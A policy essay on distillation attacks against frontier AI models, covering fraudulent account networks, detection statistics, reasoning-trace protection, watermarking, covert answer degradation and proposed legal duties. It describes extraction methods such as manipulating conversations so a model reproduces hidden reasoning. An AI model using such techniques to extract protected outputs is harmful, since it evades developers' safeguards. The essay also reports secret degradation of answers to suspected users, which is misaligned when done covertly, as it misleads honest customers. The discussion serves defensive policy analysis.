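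Just Security replies to the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, while writers who believe an American lab infringed their copyright can sue it in an American court. It adds that the government's interest in keeping frontier capabilities away from the Chinese military doesn't depend on whether AI companies have behaved well. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't make learning from another model's output wrong in itself. Sokhansanj agrees that the wrong lies in the false identities and evaded bans, and concludes that policy should target those. How much a government should spend on stopping the fraud depends on the harm that follows, which is uncertain because the labs' gain from distillation is uncertain.

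Lambert relays a strategic argument for restraint from Kevin Xu. Labs that rely on answers from American models may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and cutting them off could force them to learn. The argument assumes that these labs neglect their own research while they can distill, but their record in reinforcement learning suggests that they don't.

People who think the wrong lies in the fraud tend to dislike the term "distillation attack". Toner put it in quotation marks in her Senate testimony. Lambert calls it "a horrible term" and prefers jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that the phrase will taint a technique that academics and small companies depend on, and that vague laws will make it risky to build on Chinese open models even if no law bans them outright.

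Wildeford and Bearman do use the term, and distinguish an attack from ordinary distillation by its intent to replicate frontier capabilities in a rival model. SCSP instead bases the distinction on authorization, and is chiefly concerned with labs that use deception or evade access controls. The choice would matter a great deal in a statute, because a rule based on intent to compete could cover xAI, going by Musk's own testimony, while a rule based on deception would cover only those who lied about who they were or evaded a ban.

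## What can developers do to stop it, and what does that cost?

Developers can act against distillation without a new law because they already decide who may open an account, how much each account may use and how much of the model's work to send back. They also have a motive to act because, as CNAS points out, strengthening a competitor costs them more than they earn in fees from distillers.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies immediately do three things. They should detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks and act against them. They should "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. And they should share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several companies can look harmless to each of them. Developers had started doing all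 three before the advisory, with mixed results.

### Checking who the customer is

To enforce a regional limit, a developer compares what customers report about themselves with what it can observe. If a customer with an Ohio billing address connects from Hong Kong, the developer can ask for identity papers or a live check. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up false accounts.

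The new checks have had little visible effect. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began two months later, used about as many false accounts as the three February campaigns combined and produced about 74 percent more exchanges. It might have been larger without the checks, but they clearly didn't make accounts scarce. The gray market's discounts also suggest that accounts are easy to get, though sales of customers' logs subsidize some of those discounts.

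Safeguards against distillation burden some honest customers more than others. An identity check is a minor step for a bank with a signed contract, but a student, an independent security researcher or a two-person startup may not have the documents to pass one. Regional limits also push Chinese students and programmers who have no interest in training a rival model to use the proxy networks, and their fees help keep those networks in business. Developers can't simply block the networks' servers because, according to CNAS, the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic.

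### Finding accounts that act together

The number of requests from a single account is weak evidence of distillation. The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved about 16.55 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 690 per account. A programmer who sends Claude 30 requests every working day reaches that number in about a month.

The average number of exchanges per account varied between labs. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each account must have averaged at least 3,400. That is a lot for one person, but not for a software team over several months.

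Developers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. It has built software to find such groups, as well as classifiers, which are programs that recognize typical distillation prompts, such as requests for the model to write out its reasoning. With these tools it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This is the best public evidence that detection can work early enough to be useful, although MiniMax's campaign was still the largest of the three.

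Innocent users can show the same signs. Two hundred students who share a university network, a payment account and a homework assignment will send similar requests at similar times, and so will a company that uses Claude to sort thousands of insurance claims.

Usage limits are less precise. If the Alibaba campaign spread its traffic evenly, a daily cap of about 13 exchanges per account would have halved it. Many paying programmers would reach that cap in a morning, and the operators could have made up the difference by opening more accounts. Limits are more useful for spotting suspicious accounts. According to CyberInsider, the agencies advise companies to watch for consumer subscriptions with enterprise-level traffic, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, automated use around the clock, and accounts shared across several network addresses.

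Even a good detector wrongly flags many legitimate accounts when fraud is rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 1 percent of the others. It would catch 22,800 fraudulent accounts and wrongly flag about 99,800 legitimate ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
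| Fraudulent | 24,000 | 22,800 | 1,200 |
| Honest | 9,976,000 | 99,760 | 9,876,240 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 122,560 | 9,877,440 |

Only about 19 percent of the flags are correct (22,800 out of 122,560). For 95 percent to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1,200 honest customers, or one in 8,300.

A second check on the flagged accounts helps a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 21,660 of the fraudulent accounts and only about 1,000 of the honest ones, so nearly 96 percent of the confirmed flags would be right. Real checks are rarely independent, and the insurance company that trips a detector for repetitive prompts will probably trip one for high volume too. Still, developers have good reason to investigate before they punish anyone, and to start with a reversible step, such as asking for identification.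 That takes an honest customer a few minutes, while losing an account in the middle of a project may set them back days.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

A developer can also make each account less useful to a distiller by withholding information, most obviously the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning in its o-series models, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4 (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

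Hiding the reasoning protects some skills more than others. In the *Distillation Game* experiments, reasoning traces helped the small student model far more with easy word problems than with competition mathematics. Hiding the reasoning also does not stop a lab from using the developer's model to grade its own model's work.

When developers hide a model's full reasoning, customers lose a way to check the model. If a programmer's AI agent deletes the wrong file, the summary of its reasoning may leave out the step where it went wrong. Withholding token probabilities also prevents researchers from using them to measure a model's confidence.

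Attackers can still extract reasoning that developers hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning that began no later than the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model so that it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

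Anthropic changed its API in response to a similar problem. Claude keeps no memory between requests, so a customer's software has to send back the whole conversation at every turn, including Claude's earlier reasoning in encrypted blocks that the customer can't read. According to the help-center version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers commonly altered earlier parts of a conversation to get at this reasoning. The API now checks that everything before a block is exactly as it was when Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the block and lets Claude answer without it.

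Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On two later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all API users. On those two and some others, a reasoning block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, so a distiller whose account is banned can't reuse its reasoning blocks in the next one.

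The check also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. It therefore reaches customers whom Anthropic may not be able to see.

Some honest developers have to rewrite their software. Programs often shorten a long conversation to save money, insert a reminder or change the available tools mid-task, and any of these changes can now cause an error. Letting the API drop the reasoning avoids the error but can "significantly increase" the number of tokens Claude writes, and therefore the bill. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, a company that deletes a client's personal data from a stored conversation also has to delete all of Claude's reasoning after that point. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits, and people who use Claude through its own apps don't have to change anything.

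Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens".

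The two ranges are equivalent, since a tenfold drop is 90 percent and a hundredfold drop is 99 percent. Reasoning tokens are only part of what a distiller can use, and the reported drop may not cover ordinary answers or grading. It is also presumably based on the traffic that Anthropic recognizes as distillation, so if some labs have moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't spotted, the real drop would be smaller than the measured one. Even so, the result is much better than anything developers have reported for identity checks and bans.

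### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The agencies' advice to alter responses goes further, because it affects the answers themselves. CyberInsider reports that they suggest making the model reason less deeply or sending suspicious requests to a less capable model. Neither method requires the developer to plant false information, though a weaker model will make more mistakes. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the developer would not tell the user that the response had been altered.

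Secrecy can make sense because a banned lab knows at once that the developer has found it, and can move to another route. A lab that doesn't know its data is poor will keep paying for it and may train a worse model on it.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't find out. In the example above, a developer that secretly altered its answers to every flagged account would give worse answers to 99,760 honest customers in order to reach 22,800 fraudulent ones. A customer who loses an account can complain and perhaps get it back, but a small clinic that pays for the best model and receives a weaker one has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and even then may not connect the mistake with the model.

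The agencies' advice is somewhat more careful than that. Their summary refers to "suspected" distillation, but Hsiao and CyberInsider both report that the agencies would reserve altered answers for high-confidence cases. The Next Web adds that they want providers to inform legitimate researchers. Both conditions help, but the developer still judges its own accuracy, and customers who don't know about the practice can't report its mistakes. The agencies also say Chinese labs run quality checks to spot such countermeasures. A well-staffed lab may therefore notice secretly altered answers sooner than a small business would.

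Some of these defenses are already in use. Libon and colleagues describe a leak of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which revealed that the API silently added made-up tool descriptions to the instructions in some sessions. The API also replaced some of the model's reasoning with summaries. Customers learned of these measures from the leak, whereas the newer check on reasoning blocks is public, and the API reports which blocks it has dropped. The open approach is fairer, and it is the one that has produced impressive results.

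Researchers have tried to avoid false positives by altering the text for everyone, in a way that hurts a student model but not a human reader. One such method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate, at each step of the teacher's writing, which tokens would make the student worse if it trained on them. It then makes the teacher somewhat more likely to choose those tokens. Strengthening this adjustment does more damage to the student, but also to the teacher's answers.

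Libon and colleagues report that this method lowered a student model's accuracy on grade-school math by about 40 percent, but also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 20 percent. No developer could impose that on all its customers, who would be paying for a frontier model and getting the performance of an older one. Sample traces in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) show that this method and another can also degrade the text users read. That paper proposes traces that are harder to tell from normal ones, and reports that students still learn less from them.

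Rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has finished seems to sacrifice less performance. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a teacher's traces according to simple instructions. Students learned much less from the rewritten traces, while the teacher's own performance held steady or improved. If that held up in practice, a developer could rewrite every user's traces without having to guess who was distilling the model.

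Antidistillation defenses may fail in practice. Libon and colleagues point out that the published tests of these methods, including the one by Ma and colleagues, assume an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answer. When they tested antidistillation sampling against a slightly more resourceful attacker, the student model recovered a significant part of its accuracy. They warn that a defense with untested limits can create "a false sense of security", especially if lawyers or regulators rely on it. According to Javaheri and colleagues, such defenses also break easily after reinforcement learning, which a lab near the frontier does anyway.

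### Marking the answers

A watermark can help prove distillation afterward, but it doesn't prevent it. The developer adds a faint statistical pattern to its model's text. A model trained on enough of that text picks up the pattern, so the developer can later prompt a suspected model and look for the pattern in its answers.

Suppose, as a crude example, that ordinary models begin a concluding sentence with "hence" 5 percent of the time, and a developer makes its own model do so 30 percent of the time. A student trained partly on that model's text might do it 20 percent of the time. In 1,000 concluding sentences, an ordinary model would write "hence" about 50 times, give or take 7, and the student about 200 times. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Real watermarks have to be much less conspicuous, so detecting them takes more text.

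Ma and colleagues found that their rewritten traces could carry a watermark that showed up reliably in student models, with "essentially no false alarms". Honest customers would lose little, since the rewriting keeps the answers correct and the text coherent. If this works at full scale, it would provide public evidence that is now missing. If Fable's text had carried a watermark, outside experts could have checked the White House's claim about Kimi K3 by testing the open-weight model for it, provided Anthropic told them what to look for.

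A positive watermark test would show that a model's text ended up in the training data, but not how it got there, which is the most contested question. A lab might have used false accounts, bought a reseller's logs or collected answers people had posted online. The watermark might even pass from a Chinese open-weight model to an American startup that legally trains on its output.

### Conversations bought from real users

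Every defense against false accounts depends on the distiller asking the questions itself. But a lab can instead buy conversations that other people have already had, either from a proxy network or from a business with a valid account. When the seller is such a business, the developer sees a paying customer doing real work and has nothing unusual to detect.

The size of the market for third-party conversation logs is unknown. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls buying these conversations "an elusive vector" but suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop. A lab that buys logs can't choose the questions or aim them at a weak spot in its own model. But Libon and colleagues note that good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, and logs include real prompts.

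A developer can forbid resale in its terms, but it will rarely find out when a customer breaks them. It has more control over what the logs contain. If customers see only a summary of the reasoning, that is all they can sell, and an encrypted block that works in only one account is worth little to a buyer. A watermark would stay in the logs after they are sold. Customers can still resell final answers, finished code and the steps an agent took, because the developer can't withhold what they paid for.

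Developers also depend on one another and on the cloud providers and resellers that hold some of the evidence. The agencies' advice to share information addresses this, but no developer can follow it alone.

### How much more expensive distillation has become

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that company defenses are necessary but not enough. The labs presumably knew they were breaking the terms of use, and they went ahead because the expected cost was "trivial relative to the value of the extracted capabilities". That judgment is based on the campaigns that companies disclosed in February, and it fits them well, since even by the highest estimate the three labs' data would have cost only $10 million at list price.

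Anthropic's newer defenses could raise the cost of distillation. If a lab got a tenth as much useful data for its money and could buy more to make up the shortfall, the same data would cost $100 million. If it got a hundredth as much, the data would cost $1 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because the drop Anthropic measured is in reasoning tokens, which are only part of what a lab collects, and because many distillers pay less than the list price.

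IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. By comparison, distillation would still be cheap at $100 million for a lab that would otherwise have to develop the same skills itself. At $1 billion, most Chinese labs would have to find another approach.

Foreign labs could instead pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as Beren suggests. Developers therefore only need to make distillation more expensive than that, not impossible. They may be getting close for Claude's reasoning traces, but nothing published so far suggests that the price has risen much for ordinary answers, grading or bought conversations.

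## Should the law require developers to treat distillation as a security problem?

Developers built their defenses against distillation voluntarily. The security duties in the main laws on frontier AI concern theft of the model itself, so a company could comply with all of them while a foreign lab collected millions of its model's answers.

### What frontier-AI laws require now

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each law requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), the framework has to cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A distiller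 never obtains the weights, so this duty doesn't apply to distillation.

California's rule on reporting incidents is narrower still. A developer must tell the state within 15 days about unauthorized access to its model's weights, including outright theft, but only if the access results in death or injury.

Distillation doesn't fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk either. The definition requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a frontier model must commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, escape its developer's control, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. In a distillation campaign, people ask questions and the model answers them. A developer might argue that its lost know-how counts as property damage, since the law covers intangible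 property, but the campaign would still have to match one of those three kinds of incident. The law also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on weights and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Such a requirement is probably the easiest way to get distillation reported under an existing law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits the department with almost a decade at the forefront of cybersecurity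 regulation. But the department would have to justify the reports on grounds of safety, and protecting Anthropic's sales would not be enough. The law firm also warns that New York's and California's laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copied the clause on weights, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted version includes it. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company is complying with the law and its own framework, so the auditor would examine defenses against distillation only if the company had written them into the framework.

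In Europe, developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcement. The code's security appendix is far more specific than the American laws. It calls for encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and doing background checks on staff who can reach them. Its closest measure to a defense against distillation is "output rate limiting", which it recommends to stop the weights themselves from leaking out through an interface. Such a limit can slow the transfer of one enormous file, but it does much less to prevent distillation from ordinary answers sent to 25,000 accounts.

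The focus on weights makes sense because a thief who has them gets the whole model at once. The American laws also aim to prevent mass casualties, and distillation contributes to those at most indirectly. Legislators who wanted to cover distillation would first have to decide that it endangers the public as well as the developer's business.

The three state laws could still cover distillation indirectly. Each framework has to describe how the company incorporates national standards, and each state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. If a federal agency published a standard on distillation and a developer promised in its framework to follow it, that promise would become enforceable. But the developer could leave the standard out on the ground that frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to promise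 little.

### Possible duties, from lightest to heaviest

Congress's current push for security rules has little to do with distillation. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats want new safeguards because frontier models carried out hacks on their own during testing, while Republicans complain that the government doesn't enforce existing laws. But a general security bill could easily include a provision on distillation, which could be anything from optional advice to a duty backed by liability in court.

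| Duty | What a developer would have to do | Who would enforce it | Proposed for distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nothing, unless it chose to follow the guidance | Nobody | Yes, in two House bills and by IAPS |
| Published plan | Describe its defenses and keep to the description | State attorneys general, under the present model | No, but a small amendment to the state laws would do it |
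| Incident reports | Tell the government about a campaign within a fixed time | A state or federal regulator | Only as voluntary information sharing |
| Compulsory customer verification | Confirm who its customers are before serving them | A regulator with inspectors, as in banking | Critics of the labs favor strict checks, but neither House bill requires them |
| Audited minimum standards | Maintain specified defenses and pay an outside auditor to test them | Auditors, backed by a regulator | IAPS proposes minimum standards, without compulsory audits |
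| Liability for negligence | Take reasonable care or pay for the resulting harm | Courts | Not in either House bill |

Voluntary guidance has the most support. In October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the sharing that open models depend on. (A different bill with the same name, which Starks (2026) describes in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own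 proposal*, would pay for a $100 million program to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier models.)

Harrigan fears that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind. He believes Chinese labs let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, and save their money to overtake the United States if its AI market falters. He does not claim that the government has shown this. If he is right, voluntary advice to companies is a surprisingly mild remedy.

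Frontier developers already know more about distillation than NIST does, so guidance would do more for other companies. IAPS proposes a NIST framework covering access controls, monitoring, prevention and response, and expects it to mainly benefit smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers that lack the expertise to design their own defenses. Frontier developers now share warning signs case by case, and the framework would also make that exchange permanent. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation recommends that NIST write standards for limiting abusive API activity and tracing who is responsible, and considers such standards worthwhile even if sanctions fail.

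The Model Theft Act, a House bill mainly about identifying and punishing foreign distillers, would also have the Commerce Department publish best practices. In its follow-up memo, IAPS points out that the draft would require Commerce to give advice on preventing and responding to distillation, but wouldn't require the study behind that advice to cover either subject. Another House bill, H.R. 9363, goes slightly beyond guidance. The June text from the House Science Committee (2026) lists "model extraction" among seven threats for which the government would evaluate and improve security measures, and would let companies volunteer their systems for testing.

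Legislators could require companies to publish a plan against distillation by adding only a few words to the state laws, for example "and model outputs from unauthorized large-scale extraction" after the clause on weights. Each company would choose its own defenses and answer to the state for following the plan. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. This approach suits distillation well because the methods change every few months. A detailed public plan would also help distillers, but the state laws already let companies black out passages to protect their cybersecurity, provided they describe what they removed and why.

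Incident reports would give the government a view across all developers at once, which it now lacks. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba reached the Senate seven weeks after the first exchanges included in its count. Requiring a report within 72 hours of the first reasonable suspicion might have produced a warning while the campaign was still going on. The rule would need a threshold, since developers presumably see small suspicious clusters all the time. It could also discourage detection, because a company that looked harder for distillation would find more to report, and could avoid paperwork and publicity by looking less. Requiring a minimum effort at detection would reduce that incentive.

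Minimum standards have the opposite weakness, because they tend to preserve the methods in use when they were written. A standard drafted in February 2026 would probably have emphasized tighter checks on new accounts, which had little visible effect. Anthropic's most effective known measure, the check on encrypted reasoning blocks, didn't exist yet. An auditor could avoid this problem by testing results. It could hire a team to pose as distillers, give them a budget and a few months, and measure how much useful data they collected before the developer caught them. Nobody seems to have proposed this for distillation, but lawmakers are starting to set up systems for compulsory audits. Besides the Illinois law, a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have a government center license independent auditors to check whether large developers meet the bill's transparency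 requirements, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Liability would be the heaviest duty and the hardest to use. Courts often judge carelessness by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. But somebody has to bring the case, and the most obvious victim of distillation is the developer, which can't sue itself. If a foreign army used a distilled model in an attack, the victims would have to prove that the American developer's weak checks let the lab in, that the stolen answers improved the model, and that the improvement contributed to their injuries. Researchers can't yet measure even roughly how much the stolen answers improve a model. New York's law creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations, and it preserves a developer's right to blame somebody else for the harm.

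### Three tests for giving developers a duty

A legal duty makes the most sense when the party it falls on controls access, can prevent the harm at a lower cost than anyone else, and would otherwise ignore harm to other people.

Developers control access through their own APIs and subscriptions, but they have much less control over access through cloud providers and resellers. If the law required developers to know every user of a model, they couldn't comply without help.

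*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the legal-economics term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The owner of an API sees new accounts, payments, proxies and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. The argument is convincing for detecting distillation, because Anthropic can search for repeated prompts in traffic that already passes through its computers, while a government agency would first have to obtain millions of private conversations. It is less convincing for identifying who is behind an account. If a Beijing lab has bought a trading company in Singapore, a bank or an intelligence agency may find out more cheaply than an AI company.

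Whether the law is needed depends on the third test. Suppose a security measure costs a developer $100 million, saves it $60 million in lost sales and spares the public $90 million in harm. Society gains a net $50 million, but the developer loses $40 million, so it won't buy the measure voluntarily.

The government could close that gap by contributing a little over $40 million. It could also make the developer pay for the harm to the public, in which case skipping the measure would cost the developer $150 million, compared with $100 million for buying it. Or it could require the measure and impose a large enough penalty on companies that refuse. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't change the decision unless the state could prove more than 40 separate violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Illinois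 maximum at $1 million the first time a company breaks the law and $3 million after that, which isn't much stronger. A public finding that a company broke the law might hurt it more than the fine.

Any losses to startups and researchers from good open models becoming scarcer must also be subtracted from the public's $90 million. If they lost $55 million, the total benefit would fall to $95 million, and the same duty would waste $5 million. Nobody has measured the public harm or the public gain, so a legislature that imposed an expensive duty today would be guessing at the most important number.

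Even a developer that is willing to pay for security can't protect the public alone, because a lab it blocks can distill a competitor's model instead. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop extraction. This part of the problem would remain even if every company meant well, and a common minimum standard would deal with it.

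### What customer checks cost banks, and what they achieve

Banking is the obvious precedent for compulsory customer verification. Since 2003, American banks have had to collect a new personal customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify who the customer is. They must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury. The government imposed these duties partly because a bank earns fees from a drug dealer's deposits while other people suffer from the drug trade, which is the gap that the third test describes.

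The costs are substantial and fall more heavily on small banks. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the 11 American banks it examined had each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million complying with the money-laundering rules in 2018. These costs were around 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs on average, slightly more than reporting suspicious activity.

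The results depend on what one measures. In the same study, about 72 percent of the federal investigators and prosecutors surveyed had used banks' reports in their work, so the records do help solve crimes. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized and froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money moving through the financial system. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that banks will be careful. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

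This record is mildly discouraging for AI developers, because banks' checks are much better at producing records for investigators than at keeping criminals out, and records are less useful against distillation. A bank that discovers a launderer can freeze any money left in the account, and a court may order its return, but when a developer closes a distiller's account, the lab keeps every answer it has already saved. The people responsible are usually in China, beyond the reach of American prosecutors, so good records would mainly help the government decide whom to sanction.

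Banks also keep their costs down by requiring little information from low-risk customers and more from the rest. An AI developer could likewise let a student ask a few dozen questions a day without identification and require proof of identity only from heavy users. But most of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign would probably have fallen below that threshold too.

The cost of evading a check matters as much as the cost of doing it. Suppose a developer checks 10 million accounts at $2 each, or $20 million in total, to find 24,000 false ones. The distillers respond by paying 24,000 people $20 each to complete the checks, as the gray market already does on a smaller scale. That costs $480,000, about one-fortieth of what the developer spent. The developer would still learn something, for instance when the same face appeared on six accounts. But if a law only required developers to collect documents,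 the main result would be a large collection of documents, some of them forged.

### Would developers rather lobby than check their customers?

Some critics of the labs dispute that the problem is hard. They argue that strict identity checks and limits on payment methods would destroy the account farms, and that the labs avoid these measures because they would slow revenue growth. According to these critics, American labs prefer to ask Washington to ban or punish their Chinese competitors, since the government then bears the expense and the labs lose no customers.

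Distillers' fees are too small to explain lax checks, but the fear of losing honest customers, who are worth far more, could. If a developer sells $5 billion a year to people who sign up online, and extra paperwork drives away 1 percent of those sales, it loses $50 million a year. A manager could reasonably conclude that the paperwork costs more than the distillation it prevents, especially if a competitor lets customers start in two minutes. This is a good argument for a rule covering all the large developers, because none of them would lose customers to a laxer rival.

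Stout also argues that restricting open models while tolerating weak API security would create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. If the government banned competitors' open models, a lab would lose less business when distillers got through, so it would have less reason to keep them out. He reads the White House's allegation against Moonshot as a description of a "failure of API security". However, he doesn't propose a new statute, because he expects better security at the labs to arrive faster than legislation and to be more precise. One could therefore agree with him that labs should be responsible for preventing distillation and still oppose a legal duty.

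The labs' conduct only partly fits the critics' account. Anthropic has long lobbied for controls on chip exports, which don't inconvenience its customers. But it also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and it introduced a check on reasoning blocks that inconvenienced honest developers, though neither the state laws nor the EU code required it. Its commercial motive seems to have been enough to prompt the check.

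That weakens the case for requiring developers to adopt technical defenses that also protect their profits, but it has much less effect on the case for requiring incident reports. A company that warns the government or a rival spends some staff time and may be embarrassed, while others get most of the benefit. Without a rule, companies are likely to report too few incidents.

### What a duty would cost everyone else

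Compulsory verification would leave AI companies holding identity papers for millions of people alongside their conversations, which often include medical worries, legal problems and unpublished work. A breach that exposed both would be worse than one that exposed either alone. People in countries where the government punishes dissent might stop using the services. Checking everyone in the example above would burden about 416 honest customers for each false account, even if the checks made no mistakes.

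Some ordinary research looks like distillation. For example, someone comparing five models may send each of them 10,000 standard questions and save the full answers. Maldonado warns in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that a badly drafted law could criminalize academic benchmarking, or restrict American developers' own use of distillation while foreign developers continue to use it. A duty on developers wouldn't make benchmarking a crime, but a company that could be fined for missing a distiller, and not for turning away a researcher, would soon start turning researchers away. A rule could reduce that pressure by giving researchers a quick way to register and appeal, and by judging developers on their overall effort instead of on each account they miss.

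Small developers are easier to protect. The state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties. The same limit would suit a duty on distillation, since foreign labs mostly want answers from the strongest models. Small customers would still have to pass whatever customer checks the law required large developers to run.

Some duties would place very little of this burden on customers. In Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly's *EFF to Lawmakers* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, urged lawmakers to base any cybersecurity rules for AI on established good practice. Published plans and incident reports can meet that standard now, because state laws already include both and neither dictates how a company treats its customers. Stopping distillation has no comparable established practice, only a few companies' methods with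 a short record. NIST would have to do its work before any technical standard became compulsory, which is a fair reason to support the Harrigan bill even if one doubts that voluntary advice will achieve much by itself.

### Models that anyone can download

Requiring developers to guard a model's answers does not prevent distillation once they have published the weights. Anyone can then run the model on rented or private computers and ask it ten million questions, with no account to verify, no usage limit and no company monitoring the traffic. The license may also allow distillation, as DeepSeek's does for R1. The state laws' security clauses make a similar exception for published models, since they cover only "unreleased" weights.

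The law would then require an American company that sells access to its model to protect the model's answers, but would place no such duty on one that gives an equally capable model away. This difference makes some sense if the aim is to protect abilities that aren't yet public. But it would be hard to justify an expensive duty on the first company if a foreign lab could learn nearly the same things from the second company's model.

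The benefit of a duty therefore depends on how far ahead the closed models are. IAPS cites a British government assessment from spring 2026 that put the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier. Stout takes the July release of Kimi K3 as a sign that the gap may now be a matter of quarters. Open-weight models will probably be able to do whatever closed models can do today within a year, and distilling the open-weight models will then be lawful and easy. At best, a duty on developers would protect each new ability until an open-weight model matches it.

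A duty could extend to open models only if it applied before publication. A developer might have to consider what rivals could learn from the model, or train it on watermarked text so that others could later recognize models distilled from it. But the developer would have little basis to object to distillation that its own license allows. A requirement to withhold models that are too useful for distillation would restrict open release. That would do much more harm to the researchers and startups that rely on open models, and it wouldn't bind Chinese labs.

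## What should be required of cloud providers and resellers?

A business can use Claude without dealing with Anthropic by buying access from Amazon or a reseller. A law that put security duties only on developers would not cover that traffic, and would probably increase it, because the accused labs switch to another route as soon as one closes.

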